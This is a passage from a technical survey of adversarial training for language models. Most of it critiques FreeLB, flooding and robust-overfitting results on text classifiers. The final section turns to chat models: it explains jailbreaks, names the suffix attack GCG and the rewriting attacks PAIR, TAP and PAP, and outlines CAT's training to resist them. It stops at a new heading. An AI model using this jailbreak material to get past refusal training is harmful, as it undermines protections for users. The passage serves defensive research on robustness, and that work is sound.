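Calibration left FreeLB's gains on Rotten Tomatoes almost unchanged, so they are not an illusion of this kind, but they are small. After calibration, FreeLB beat ordinary training by 1.7 points under TextFooler, 3.9 under PWWS and 4.5 under DeepWordBug. The TextFooler gain is no larger than the standard deviation between FreeLB runs, so it may be due to chance.

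These runs used five ascent steps of length 0.03 from a random start of length at most 0.05, so no perturbation could be longer than 0.2, although the norm bound was 1. The gains may be small partly because the perturbations were short, and they are weak evidence of how FreeLB performs with longer ones.

The result also doesn't show that the larger gains in other experiments are real. In Raina and colleagues' test on AG News, FreeLB raised accuracy under TextFooler from 31.6% to 44.1%, but they report no calibrated figure for this model. On a set of Twitter messages labeled by emotion, FreeLB was slightly less robust than ordinary training under all four attacks.

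Calibration matters most for FreeLB++, the variant with long perturbations, because it has the largest reported gains, some of them on AG News. Raina and colleagues did not test FreeLB++, but their experiments with DDi-AT give some reason to expect that a longer search produces real robustness. With three ascent steps, calibration reduced DDi-AT's accuracy under PWWS from 61.1% to 23.1%. With seven steps, it reduced accuracy only from 40.1% to 31.2%, so the apparent robustness was lower than with three steps but the real robustness was higher. However, DDi-AT is a different method, and its results varied widely between runs.

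### Training at a high temperature

Raina and colleagues also used temperature as a defence, dividing the scores by 200 during training but not at test time. To reach a low loss with the divided scores, the model has to push the classes' scores much further apart. The researchers suggest that an attack then has to change the scores by more to alter the answer.

These are the results on Rotten Tomatoes, all after calibration:

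| Training | Clean | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.56 | 32.40 | 18.79 | 21.36 | 21.11 |
| Ordinary, T = 200 | 87.55 | 35.83 | 26.83 | 31.49 | 35.18 |
| FreeLB | 88.74 | 32.52 | 19.51 | 24.55 | 24.52 |
| FreeLB, T = 200 | 88.02 | 35.15 | 25.17 | 29.96 | 31.49 |

The high temperature raised FreeLB's accuracy under TextFooler by 5.7 points and lowered its clean accuracy by 0.7 points. Ordinary training at the same temperature did at least as well under every attack, so FreeLB added no measurable robustness beyond what the temperature provided.

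The FreeLB comparison is slightly confounded by parameter-gradient normalization. The high-temperature runs used it, but the figures for FreeLB at normal temperature are identical to those without it. The effect is probably small, because normalization changed the calibrated accuracy of ordinary training by only about one point.

Calibration is essential for judging this defence too. Before calibration, the ordinary model trained at T = 200 seemed to keep 56.6% accuracy under TextFooler, more than twice its real accuracy. The benefit also depends on the dataset. On AG News, raising the training temperature to 20 lowered calibrated accuracy under TextFooler from 29.5% to 23.5%. With about a tenth of the training texts, the same change raised it from 32.3% to 38.3%. Raina and colleagues leave the reason to future work.

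### AdvGLUE and fixed adversarial texts

A fixed set of adversarial texts avoids the problem of a misled search, because the texts are created without using the model under test. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built such a set, AdvGLUE, from five GLUE tasks. They attacked a BERT model, a RoBERTa model and an ensemble of RoBERTa models, and kept only the altered texts that all three misclassified. For word-level attacks, they also discarded texts with more than 15% of the words changed. At least four of five human annotators then had to agree on the original label. About 90% of the automatically generated texts failed these checks.

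RoBERTa-large averaged 50.21% on AdvGLUE with ordinary fine-tuning and 50.47% with FreeLB. Wang, Xu and colleagues call FreeLB "particularly helpful" for RoBERTa's robustness, but a quarter of a point doesn't support that. The average also hides large differences between types of text:

| Type of alteration | Texts | Ordinary RoBERTa | RoBERTa with FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms (TextFooler) | 431 | 56.5 | 52.0 |
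| Typos (TextBugger) | 933 | 57.2 | 53.2 |
| Words that fit the context (BERT-Attack) | 324 | 60.5 | 52.9 |
| Words from a knowledge base (SememePSO) | 496 | 49.8 | 51.2 |
| Several word-level methods combined | 362 | 55.9 | 52.2 |
| Changed sentence structure | 672 | 50.5 | 50.8 |
| Distracting additions | 1,013 | 41.9 | 37.7 |
| Negation and order of events (CheckList) | 303 | 37.8 | 66.9 |
| Numerical reasoning (StressTest) | 194 | 28.4 | 23.7 |
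| Written by people to fool a model (ANLI) | 193 | 16.6 | 29.0 |
| Misleading extra sentences (AdvSQuAD) | 57 | 35.1 | 64.9 |

FreeLB did worse than ordinary RoBERTa on four of the five word-level types, by 3.7 to 7.6 points. Ordinary RoBERTa should have been at a disadvantage, because two of the three models used to select the texts were based on it. FreeLB's large gains came on CheckList, ANLI and AdvSQuAD, which test reasoning and reading more than resistance to substituted words.

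The results also differed sharply by task. FreeLB raised accuracy from 45.4% to 62.2% on RTE but lowered it from 50.8% to 31.6% on the main MNLI test. The benchmark results include no measure of variation across random seeds, so some of these differences may come from chance variation between training runs. The choice of pretrained model mattered more than FreeLB, since an ordinary DeBERTa-large averaged 60.9%.

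Fixed texts can't measure what happens when an attacker adapts to the model, so they complement a calibrated attack instead of replacing it.

### Robustness under stricter substitutions

Ivgi and Berant made the attacks more realistic. They noticed that TextFooler's usual rules let it replace "compelling" with "unconvincing" in a positive review, which reverses the meaning. They limited changes to at most 10% of the words. Each substitute also had to keep the same part of speech, preserve the meaning as measured by a sentence encoder, and not make the sentence much less likely under the language model GPT-2.

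They checked these rules with 25 graduate students, who labelled original texts and texts altered by the BFF attack. The students' accuracy fell by 2 to 3 points on SST-2 and IMDB and by 5.5 points on BoolQ, so most altered texts kept their label.

Each model then faced both BFF and TextFooler, and a text counted as correct only if it withstood both. The figures are accuracy under attack in per cent:

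| Training | SST-2 | IMDB | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.5 | 41.2 | 50.0 |
| FreeLB | 82.1 | 62.5 | 55.8 |
| 4 random synonym versions of each text | 83.6 | 57.0 | 58.4 |
| 12 random synonym versions of each text | 84.2 | 60.1 | 63.0 |
| BFF at every training step | 85.3 | 78.9 | 68.7 |

FreeLB gave more protection than ordinary training on all three datasets and raised clean accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point. But on SST-2 and BoolQ it gave less protection than adding a few versions of the training text with random synonyms, which involves no search for harmful changes. It beat this method only on IMDB.

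Both attacks depend on class probabilities, and Ivgi and Berant did not report calibration. They did attack some of their models with random substitutions, which can find an adversarial text even when the probabilities do not help guide the search, but the published results of that test do not include FreeLB.

### A 2025 comparison and a defence without perturbations

Recent tests still use FreeLB as a baseline. In *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) compared it with PGD training and other defences for BERT-base, and attacked every text in the test sets instead of a sample. Their own method, PuRe, needs no adversarial training. It finds the single direction that accounts for most of the token vectors in BERT's final layer and removes it from every vector before classification. The idea is that this direction mostly carries information common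 to all words, which attacks can exploit.

The table gives accuracy under TextFooler:

| Dataset | Task | Ordinary | FreeLB | PGD training | PuRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | film reviews | 6.3 | 10.8 | 12.6 | 30.4 |
| MR | film reviews | 5.4 | 7.3 | 11.4 | 25.9 |
| CR | customer reviews | 4.0 | 11.7 | 14.6 | 37.2 |
| SUBJ | subjective or objective | 25.3 | 44.4 | 46.9 | 67.9 |
| MRPC | paraphrases | 2.3 | 11.5 | 9.9 | 17.2 |
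| SICK | whether one sentence follows from another | 20.8 | 28.1 | 37.2 | 38.7 |

FreeLB helped on every dataset but still left BERT wrong on more than half of the texts. Across these six datasets and three attacks (TextFooler, TextBugger and PWWS), PGD training was more robust than FreeLB in 14 of 18 comparisons. PGD training was also more robust under all four attacks in Raina and colleagues' test on Rotten Tomatoes. In the 2021 benchmark by Li and colleagues, however, FreeLB was more robust than PGD training in every comparison, so averaging the gradients doesn't reliably improve robustness.

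On clean texts the order was reversed, and FreeLB outperformed both PGD training and ordinary fine-tuning on all six datasets. One possible reason is that FreeLB also trains on weak perturbations near the original text.

PuRe's higher figures need the same caution as those of overconfident models. PuRe finds the dominant direction with a randomized calculation, so the same text can get slightly different probabilities each time, and this variation may distort an attack's estimate of a word's effect. With an exact calculation, accuracy under TextFooler fell from 30.4% to 24.5% on SST-2 and from 17.2% to 3.9% on MRPC, where clean accuracy also fell.

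Wang, Xiao and colleagues consider this unpredictability a benefit because it makes attacks harder to construct. But an attacker could average the answers to repeated queries, and the researchers did not report testing this or temperature calibration. Randomness doesn't explain all of PuRe's advantage over FreeLB on SST-2, because the exact version's result is still more than twice FreeLB's.

Training with PuRe took 1.2 times as long as ordinary training, compared with 2.6 times for FreeLB. It did little for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small generative model, whose accuracy rose from 5.7% to 9.1% under TextFooler and did not improve under the other two attacks. All the attacks in the comparison date from 2020 or earlier, and every model had fewer than a billion parameters.

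### FreeLB's gains side by side

Several studies measured FreeLB on the same datasets. The attack was TextFooler in every row except those of Ivgi and Berant, who combined it with BFF. All used BERT except Raina and colleagues, who used DeBERTa:

| Dataset | Study | Limit on changed words | Ordinary | FreeLB | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Ivgi and Berant | 10% | 80.5 | 82.1 | 1.6 |
| SST-2 | Zhu, Gu and colleagues | 15% | 32.8 | 42.7 | 9.9 |
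| SST-2 | Wang, Xiao and colleagues | TextAttack default | 6.3 | 10.8 | 4.4 |
| IMDB | Li and colleagues | 10% | 10.3 | 29.4 | 19.1 |
| IMDB | Ivgi and Berant | 10% | 41.2 | 62.5 | 21.3 |
| IMDB | Zhu, Gu and colleagues | 10% | 30.7 | 34.6 | 3.9 |
| AG News | Li and colleagues | 30% | 19.1 | 31.6 | 12.5 |
| AG News | Raina and colleagues | TextAttack default | 31.6 | 44.1 | 12.5 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (MR) | Raina and colleagues | TextAttack default | 17.8 | 19.5 | 1.7 |
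| Rotten Tomatoes (MR) | Wang, Xiao and colleagues | TextAttack default | 5.4 | 7.3 | 2.0 |

TextAttack is a widely used library of attacks on text. The gain is positive in every row, but its size varies even on a single dataset. On IMDB it ranges from 3.9 to 21.3 points across three studies that all let the attacker change 10% of the words. The studies differed in their synonym rules, query limits and FreeLB settings, any of which could explain the range.

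The attacker's rules affect measured robustness much more than FreeLB does. On SST-2, an ordinary BERT kept 80.5% accuracy under attack in one study and 6.3% in another. In Ivgi and Berant's experiments, the SST-2 texts were so short that the 10% limit usually let the attacker change only one word. Few attacks succeeded, so no defence could have raised accuracy by many points.

Results can differ even when the reported settings are the same. Raina and colleagues also attacked an ordinary BERT-base on Rotten Tomatoes with TextAttack's default TextFooler, and found 21.0% accuracy under attack. Wang, Xiao and colleagues found 5.4% for the same model, dataset and attack. The two models had almost the same clean accuracy (85.1% and 85.6%). Neither paper explains the 15.6-point gap in accuracy under attack, which is about eight times as large as either study's gain from FreeLB on that dataset.

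## Robust overfitting

How long a model trains can also change how robust it appears. Fine-tuning usually lasts a few epochs, but some robustness experiments run for ten or more. As training continues, a model may get better at withstanding attacks on its training texts but worse at withstanding the same attacks on new texts, which is called robust overfitting.

### Four kinds of overfitting

| Problem | What happens during training | How to detect it |
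|---|---|---|
| Ordinary overfitting | The loss on clean training data falls while the loss on clean test data rises | Compare the clean losses |
| Robust overfitting | The robust loss falls on training data and rises on test data | Run the same attack on both sets |
| Catastrophic overfitting | The model withstands the single-step attack used in training but fails against several steps | Run a multi-step attack on the training data |
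| Forgetting | The model loses useful features that it learned in pre-training | Compare its features with those of the pretrained model |

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, described robust overfitting in image classifiers. Researchers commonly train image networks for as long as possible, because clean test accuracy rarely suffers even after a network fits its training set perfectly. Accuracy under attack behaved differently. The table compares the most robust checkpoint of each PGD training run with the end of the run:

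| Dataset | Under attack, best checkpoint | Under attack, end | Clean, best checkpoint | Clean, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| ImageNet | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

On the first three datasets, clean accuracy rose slightly while accuracy under attack fell by about 7 to 8 points, so the decline was not ordinary overfitting. The final ImageNet figures are less certain because they fluctuated widely from epoch to epoch.

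On CIFAR-10, the decline began soon after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, halfway through 200 epochs. Smoother schedules and larger networks did not prevent it, although the larger networks were more robust overall. The best simple remedy was early stopping, which keeps the checkpoint that is most accurate under attack on held-out data. With early stopping based on 1,000 held-out images, a smaller network kept 53.1% accuracy under attack. Trained to the end, the same network kept 45% to 47% with penalties on large weights and about 51% with two common ways of altering the training images. Only early stopping combined with extra unlabelled images did clearly better, at 59.8%.

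The choice of checkpoint can determine which defence appears more robust. Rice and colleagues found that ordinary PGD training with early stopping matched TRADES, a newer method whose published result also came from an early checkpoint.

### Catastrophic overfitting and fixed perturbation sizes

Wong and colleagues had found a collapse in single-step training called catastrophic overfitting. Rice and colleagues also saw it on CIFAR-10 with a step size of 10/255. A step size of 7/255 avoided it, but accuracy under a multi-step attack still fell from a peak of 46.3% to 40.2% by the end of training.

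Training with a fixed perturbation size seems to contribute to the collapse. Teymourian and colleagues examined a collapsed model that had trained with perturbations of 8/255. Its accuracy under a single-step attack dropped sharply at 2/255 but stayed unexpectedly high at 6/255. The model had learned to handle particular distances from the image instead of the whole region around it. The researchers found that varying the perturbation size during training helped prevent this.

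FreeLB already trains on perturbations of several lengths, which may protect it from this collapse even when K is 2, but the experiments on images did not test FreeLB.

### Forgetting what pre-training taught

Image networks in these experiments mostly start from random weights, while BERT starts with features learned from a large body of text. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021) argue in *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?* that adversarial fine-tuning destroys some of these features. Perturbed inputs are generally unlike the pre-training texts, so fitting them should move the model further from its starting point.

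On IMDB, the distance between the fine-tuned and pretrained weights grew throughout adversarial fine-tuning, and was larger at the end when the loss emphasized robustness more. The researchers acknowledge that this is indirect evidence of forgetting, since two networks with different weights can compute similar features.

Their remedy, RIFT, adds a loss term that compares features instead of weights. For each batch of texts from one class, the fine-tuned model computes features for a perturbed text. The loss term trains the model so that these features can be used to identify the pretrained model's features for the clean version of that text among those for the other texts in the batch. This is possible only if the fine-tuned model's features retain information that the pretrained model had about the text.

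RIFT builds on ASCC, the method that keeps each perturbed embedding between a word's synonyms. These are BERT's accuracies under two synonym attacks:

| Training | IMDB, genetic | IMDB, PWWS | SNLI, genetic | SNLI, PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.1 | 40.7 | 40.1 | 19.4 |
| ASCC | 74.8 | 68.3 | 75.7 | 72.9 |
| ASCC, weights pulled towards the pretrained ones | 73.9 | 69.1 | 75.2 | 72.6 |
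| RIFT | 77.2 | 70.1 | 77.5 | 74.3 |

Preserving features helped in all four columns, while preserving weights helped in only one. RIFT also raised clean accuracy slightly, from 78.1% to 78.3% on IMDB and from 79.4% to 80.4% on SNLI. Its gains under attack, 1.4 to 2.4 points, are small compared with ASCC's own, so forgetting probably isn't the main limit on robustness here. Every method in the comparison used early stopping, so RIFT's benefit adds to that of early stopping. FreeLB's short perturbations may cause less forgetting than ASCC's long ones, but Dong, Lin and colleagues did not measure this.

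### BERT trained for 100 epochs

Zhu and Rao (2023), in *Exploring Robust Overfitting for Pre-trained Language Models*, looked for robust overfitting in text classifiers. They trained BERT-base on SST-2 for up to 100 epochs with FreeLB, TAVAT and InfoBERT, each with ten ascent steps, and measured the robust loss with a ten-step PGD attack on the embeddings. They chose PGD over TextFooler because word-level attacks combine many separate rules, so a result under one attack may not carry over to another.

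The listed settings are a step length of 0.01, a random start of size 0.02 and a norm bound of 1. Ten steps can therefore produce a perturbation of size 0.12 at most, approximately, so the norm bound has no effect. That size is well below the estimated 0.4 to 0.6 needed to swap a single token in the smaller BERT-tiny.

The robust training loss approached zero within a few epochs for all three methods, while the robust test loss rose from early in training onward. In images, by contrast, robustness had improved for many epochs before it declined. Zhu and Rao report similar curves for BERT on AG News and for DeBERTa-v3-base on both datasets, with ten epochs of training.

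A model's loss can rise without the model making more mistakes. Zhu and Rao plot robust accuracy but do not give the values, so the range of the plots shows only the most it could have fallen. In ten-epoch runs of FreeLB with dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.4, the loss ranged from about 0.5 to 1.0, while robust test accuracy stayed between roughly 76% and 84%, so any fall was under ten points. For DeBERTa on SST-2, robust test accuracy stayed above 90% with all three methods. The 100-epoch plot goes down to about 55%, but it includes InfoBERT, whose loss was abnormally high.

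Growing confidence could produce much of the rise in loss. Suppose a two-class model gets 80% of the attacked texts right and is 80% confident in every answer, right or wrong. Its average loss is 0.50. If it becomes 99% confident in the same answers, the loss on each wrong text rises from 1.6 to 4.6 and the average rises to 0.93, while accuracy stays at 80%. These average losses are close to the ones in the ten-epoch plots.

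### Whether the model memorizes its training data

To find the cause, Zhu and Rao attacked the training texts again, with ten PGD steps from new random starts. The FreeLB and TAVAT models still classified nearly 100% of them correctly. The researchers then tried attacks of up to 30 steps. Beyond about ten steps, the loss rose and accuracy fell sharply, to roughly two thirds at the lowest point in the plot. They concluded that the robust overfitting occurs because BERT has so many parameters that it memorizes the adversarial training data.

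The first result shows a large gap in robustness between training and test texts. It also rules out catastrophic overfitting, because a multi-step attack would have succeeded on the training texts too. But the perturbations change with the weights, so the model had no fixed set of adversarial data to memorize. It more likely learned the labels of the training texts and became confident throughout a small region around each one.

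The result with longer attacks provides little evidence about memorization. If the step length stayed at 0.01, 30 steps can move an embedding three times as far as ten. Even a model that had learned only general features would fail under a large enough perturbation.

A useful control would be to attack an ordinarily fine-tuned BERT after every epoch. Its robust test loss might also rise, simply because the model becomes more confident in its mistakes. Loss curves by Liu and colleagues for SST-2 and MRPC show that ordinary fine-tuning eventually raises the clean test loss. If the control's robust test loss rose too, that much of the rise under FreeLB would not be due to adversarial training. To test for memorization, one could train on randomly shuffled labels, which a model can fit only by memorizing them, and see whether the robust training loss still approaches zero.

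### Dropout, weight decay and flooding

Zhu and Rao tried three ways to keep FreeLB from overfitting. The first was more dropout. Rates between 0.1 and 0.4 lowered the robust test loss, but it still rose from epoch to epoch, and higher rates reduced robust accuracy. At rates of 0.7 to 0.9, the loss fell during training, but only because the model had learned very little. Its loss stayed at around 0.7 or higher, and a model that always gives two classes equal probability has a loss of 0.69.

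Weight decay adds a penalty on the squared weights to the loss. Coefficients of 5 and 10 slightly reduced the robust test loss in later epochs but did not stop it from rising. A coefficient of 100 raised the loss overall and lowered accuracy, while small coefficients had little effect.

Flooding worked better. Takashi Ishida and colleagues introduced it in 2020 to help ordinary training generalize. It replaces the loss *J* on each batch with

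$$\tilde J=|J-b|+b$$

where *b* is the flooding level. If *J* is above *b*, nothing changes. If *J* is below *b*, the gradient changes sign, so the update raises the loss. With *b* = 0.1, a batch loss of 0.3 stays at 0.3, but a batch loss of 0.04 becomes 0.16, and the next update pushes *J* back up towards 0.1.

With *b* = 0.1, the robust test loss of all three methods stayed low over 100 epochs, and robust accuracy improved. Zhu and Rao also varied *b* from 0 to 0.5 with FreeLB. The robust test loss was lowest at 0.2. Higher values of *b* raised the loss, but it no longer grew over time. Training accuracy fell as *b* increased, which they interpret as the model no longer memorizing all the adversarial data.

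Better calibration may explain this equally well. An average loss of *b* corresponds to a typical probability of *e*^(−*b*) for the correct class. At *b* = 0.2 this is about 82%, close to the robust test accuracy of around 80% in the ten-epoch runs. A model's test loss tends to be lowest when its confidence matches its accuracy, so the best flood level should be near 0.2 even if flooding only reduced overconfidence.

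These experiments did not include early stopping, the most effective simple remedy for robust overfitting on images. The robust test loss began rising early in training, so stopping after a few epochs, as is usual in fine-tuning, would have avoided most of the increase.

### Flooding under TextFooler

Zhu and Rao then tested whether less robust overfitting under PGD also means more protection against changed words. They used BERT-base on SST-2 and DeBERTa-v3-base on AG News, with *b* = 0.1. The attack was TextFooler:

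| Training | SST-2, clean | SST-2, attacked | AG News, clean | AG News, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.97 | 7.00 | 93.10 | 12.60 |
| FreeLB | 92.32 | 8.94 | 95.20 | 26.00 |
| FreeLB and flooding | 92.66 | 11.93 | 94.70 | 26.60 |
| TAVAT | 92.66 | 14.56 | 91.90 | 25.60 |
| TAVAT and flooding | 93.58 | 11.24 | 93.58 | 21.10 |
| InfoBERT | 92.32 | 6.31 | 93.90 | 27.50 |
| InfoBERT and flooding | 93.35 | 6.77 | 94.90 | 29.50 |

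(The clean accuracy of TAVAT with flooding on AG News repeats the SST-2 figure, so it is probably a copying error.)

On SST-2, flooding increased the number of texts that FreeLB classified correctly by 26 out of 872 and reduced TAVAT's by 29. Each change is about twice the standard error from the choice of texts, and each comes from a single training run, so the evidence for the gain is no stronger than the evidence for the loss. If anything, the loss is more consistent, because flooding also lowered TAVAT's accuracy on AG News, while it raised FreeLB's there by only 0.6 points.

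Zhu and Rao acknowledge that resistance to PGD does not reliably carry over to TextFooler, and they do not explain the TAVAT result. One possible reason for the mismatch is the length of the perturbations. Flooding can make a model generalize better within 0.12 of each text, but most word substitutions probably go further.

### Does flooding work on its own?

Liu and colleagues had reported a year earlier that flooding makes BERT much more robust without any adversarial examples. They trained each model for ten epochs and attacked the last checkpoint. For plain flooding, they searched for the best level in steps of 0.01. Their own version, Flooding-X, estimates the level from the course of training. These are the accuracies under TextFooler:

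| Training | SST-2 | IMDB | AG News | QNLI | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.8 | 24.5 | 20.5 | 5.3 | 6.4 |
| FreeLB | 15.4 | 29.5 | 32.3 | 23.3 | 8.2 |
| PGD training | 16.6 | 26.3 | 37.2 | 28.1 | 6.9 |
| Flooding | 26.4 | 39.5 | 38.8 | 24.8 | 15.9 |
| Flooding-X | 34.9 | 40.5 | 42.4 | 27.9 | 19.9 |

Flooding-X more than tripled ordinary BERT's accuracy under attack on SST-2, and it beat FreeLB on all five datasets. Under BERT-Attack on AG News, however, PGD training reached 32.8%, compared with 27.4% for Flooding-X. Some of the clean accuracies are surprisingly high. BERT-base reached 97.5% on IMDB with Flooding-X and 97.0% with FreeLB, while no defence in the 2021 benchmark by Li and colleagues exceeded 93.2%.

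Zhu and Rao could not reproduce the benefit of flooding. On SST-2, BERT's accuracy under the TextFooler attack was 7.00% without flooding, 4.93% with a flood level of *b* = 0.0125, 7.49% with *b* = 0.025 and 4.13% with *b* = 0.05. They say these levels follow the Flooding-X paper.

The choice of flooding level could account for some of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues warn that a slight change in *b* can greatly change robustness. Zhu and Rao tried flooding alone at only three levels, which didn't include the 0.1 they used with FreeLB, so their experiments can't show whether the gain with FreeLB required adversarial training. The two studies also used different test texts, 872 development sentences in one and about 1,800 test sentences in the other, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 25 points.

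Flooding-X avoids a long search for *b* by measuring whether batches help or hinder each other. It computes the gradients for the texts of each class in a batch and takes the cosine of the angle between these and the gradients for other classes in other batches. Liu and colleagues treat the point where the average cosine crosses zero as the start of overfitting, and set *b* to the training loss at that point. The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the crossing. Its definition treats a negative average as the sign of overfitting, but according to its discussion of the results, the average turns positive when the test loss begins to rise. Anyone reproducing the method could easily end up with a different *b*.

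The theoretical argument for flooding is that it leads to flatter regions of the loss. Suppose one update lowers the loss and the next raises it, both with learning rate τ. If *g* is the gradient for the weights, the two updates nearly cancel, and what remains is approximately

$$\theta_{n+1}\approx\theta_{n-1}-\frac{\tau^2}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\|g(\theta_{n-1})\|^2$$

The pair of updates thus reduces the size of the gradient. This derivation assumes that both batches have the same loss function and that training uses plain gradient descent, but BERT fine-tuning normally uses Adam. It also concerns changes to the weights, whereas an attacker changes the input. Liu and colleagues found that the loss of Flooding-X changed least when they added random noise to the embeddings, but an attacker who substitutes words chooses the changes deliberately.

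Overconfidence is another possible explanation, since it can mislead TextFooler. A flooded model could still be extremely confident on most texts, because flooding keeps the average loss of a batch above zero, not the loss of each text. In a batch of 32 texts, one text with a loss of 1.6 is enough to reach a flood level of *b* = 0.05, even if the model is almost certain about the other 31. The reversed updates also act mostly on texts the model is already unsure about, because those have the largest gradients.

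The training curves don't settle the question. Liu and colleagues report that by epoch 5 Flooding-X had about the same accuracy under attack as ordinary fine-tuning reached at the end. Accuracy under attack therefore also improved late in ordinary fine-tuning, while the training loss approached zero, as expected if growing confidence were misleading the attack. With Flooding-X, it improved most steeply after epoch 7, when most batches had fallen below the flooding level and the reversed updates had become frequent. Neither team reports its models' confidence or calibrates them before the attack. Doing both for ordinary and flooded models, with the same levels and several seeds, would show whether Flooding-X's gains are real.

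### When more epochs helped

In 2022, Zhu, Gu and colleagues found the opposite of robust overfitting. They trained on SST-2 for ten epochs with GAT, their combination of word substitutions and embedding perturbations, using 30 steps of FreeLB++. Accuracy under attack, measured after each epoch, tended to rise slowly, and they concluded that more training makes the model more robust. Bin Zhu is the first author of both the 2022 paper and the 2023 study of robust overfitting.

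The two results are compatible, because the 2022 study measured accuracy under attacks on words and the 2023 study focused on the loss under PGD. Training also differed, in that GAT includes altered texts close to the decision boundary and uses much longer perturbations, which makes its training data harder to fit. With short perturbations, BERT brought the adversarial training loss to zero within a few epochs, although Zhu, Gu and colleagues had expected that a model would lack the capacity to do so.

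The study did not calibrate its models, so growing confidence could again explain part of the rise in accuracy. Even so, the rise is a reason not to assume that a rising PGD loss makes a classifier easier to fool with synonyms.

### Does averaging the gradients affect overfitting?

FreeLB could reduce robust overfitting because its accumulated update includes gradients from shorter perturbations. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compared norm bounds from 2/255 to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and found that robust overfitting was more severe at larger bounds. At the same norm bound, FreeLB's average perturbation is shorter than the final one used in PGD training, so FreeLB should overfit less than PGD if perturbation size affects overfitting in text as it does in images.

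Theory also links overfitting to perturbation size. Several papers study stability, which means how much the trained weights change if one training example is replaced. A stable method can't depend heavily on any single example, and this limits the gap between training and test loss. *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (2022) proved that for some convex losses, the expected change in the weights is at least of the order of

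$$\eta\,\tau\sqrt{T}+\frac{L\,\tau\,T}{n}$$

after *T* updates with learning rate τ on *n* examples. *L* limits how fast the loss can change with the weights. η measures sudden jumps in the gradient, which can occur when a different perturbation becomes the worst one. More data shrinks the second term but not the first. According to the paper, the extra gap caused by adversarial training disappears as the norm bound ε approaches zero.

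*Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) derived bounds that also grow with ε and cover non-convex losses. *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (Hosseini, Cao and Sayed, 2025) found that the bound grows with both perturbation size and the number of updates when several machines train together. Its proof covers convex losses, and its experiments used logistic regression, a far simpler model than BERT.

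None of these results shows that averaging helps, because PGD training with a smaller ε would also shorten the perturbations. The theory of FreeAT doesn't separate the effect of averaging from that of shorter perturbations either. Cheng and colleagues derived a smaller bound for FreeAT than for training with a full inner maximization, but they found a comparable bound for single-step training, which updates the weights only after finding the perturbation. The advantage may therefore come from stopping the search early, which FreeLB also does when K is 2 or 3, rather than from updating the weights during the search.

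Averaging could also make overfitting worse. It gives the model several similar versions of the same texts in every update and reduces the random variation between gradients, so the model may fit its training texts sooner. Zhu and Rao's curves don't show which of these possibilities is correct because they include no PGD training.

A fair test would compare FreeLB with two versions of PGD training. One would end at δ_{K−1}, the last point on which FreeLB trains, so that both methods use K passes. The other would use a perturbation as long as FreeLB's average perturbation, to separate the effect of averaging from the effect of length. All three would need the same dropout treatment, the same number of updates and several random seeds. Measuring robust loss, robust accuracy and confidence after every epoch, on both training and test texts, would show whether averaging changes how much the model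 overfits or only how soon.

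## Embedding-space training in generative language models

A generative model writes a whole reply instead of choosing one of a few labels, as a classifier does. Adversarial training of generative models mostly aims to prevent harmful replies. Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, and a jailbreak is an altered request that gets the model to comply anyway.

These experiments mainly use two kinds of jailbreak. Suffix attacks, such as GCG, use gradients to search for a string of tokens that makes a harmful reply more likely when added to the end of the request. Rewriting attacks, such as PAIR, TAP and PAP, use another language model to rephrase the request. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful reply, so lower is better.

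### From one label to a whole reply

A generative model gives each possible next token a probability, and the probability of a reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the reply's probability. If the model gives each token of a 20-token reply a probability of 0.9, the reply's probability is 0.12 and its loss is 2.1.

A classifier with a high loss on the right label is usually wrong, but a chat model that becomes less likely to give one particular refusal may still refuse in other words. The attack used during training therefore raises the probability of a specific harmful reply. Training also needs a second loss to keep the model useful on ordinary requests, because a model that refuses everything would be perfectly robust.

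### CAT, step by step

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, introduced a method that they call CAT. Each harmful request in its training data comes with a harmful reply ŷ and the safe reply *y*, "Sorry, I can't do that". For each batch, CAT does the following:

1. Take a mixture of about one harmful request to seven ordinary conversations.
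2. Run ten ascent steps on the embeddings X of each harmful request to make ŷ more likely. Each token's perturbation has its own norm bound ε.
3. At the final perturbation δ, compute a "toward" loss, which rewards the safe reply, and an "away" loss, which penalizes the harmful one.
4. Compute the ordinary loss on the unperturbed conversations, with requests X_u and good replies y_u.
5. Add the losses and update the parameters once.

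With the published weights, the total loss is

$$-\tfrac12\log p_\theta(y\mid X+\delta)+\tfrac12\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid X+\delta)-\log p_\theta(y_u\mid X_u)$$

The away loss can keep falling without limit as the harmful reply becomes less likely, and in early experiments it dominated training. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore almost switch off the toward and away losses once they fall below set thresholds. (The printed formula does this above the threshold, which is probably a mistake, since the appendix describes the opposite.)

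FreeLB limits the perturbation of the whole text, while CAT limits the perturbation of each token to ε, so a 25-token request can have a total perturbation of 5ε under CAT. CAT sets ε relative to the average length of the model's embeddings. For the 7-billion-parameter models, ε was 5% to 7.5% of that length, which is enough to turn a typical embedding by three or four degrees. This is probably too little to swap most words for others, and perturbing existing tokens cannot add a suffix.

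### PGD training, not FreeLB

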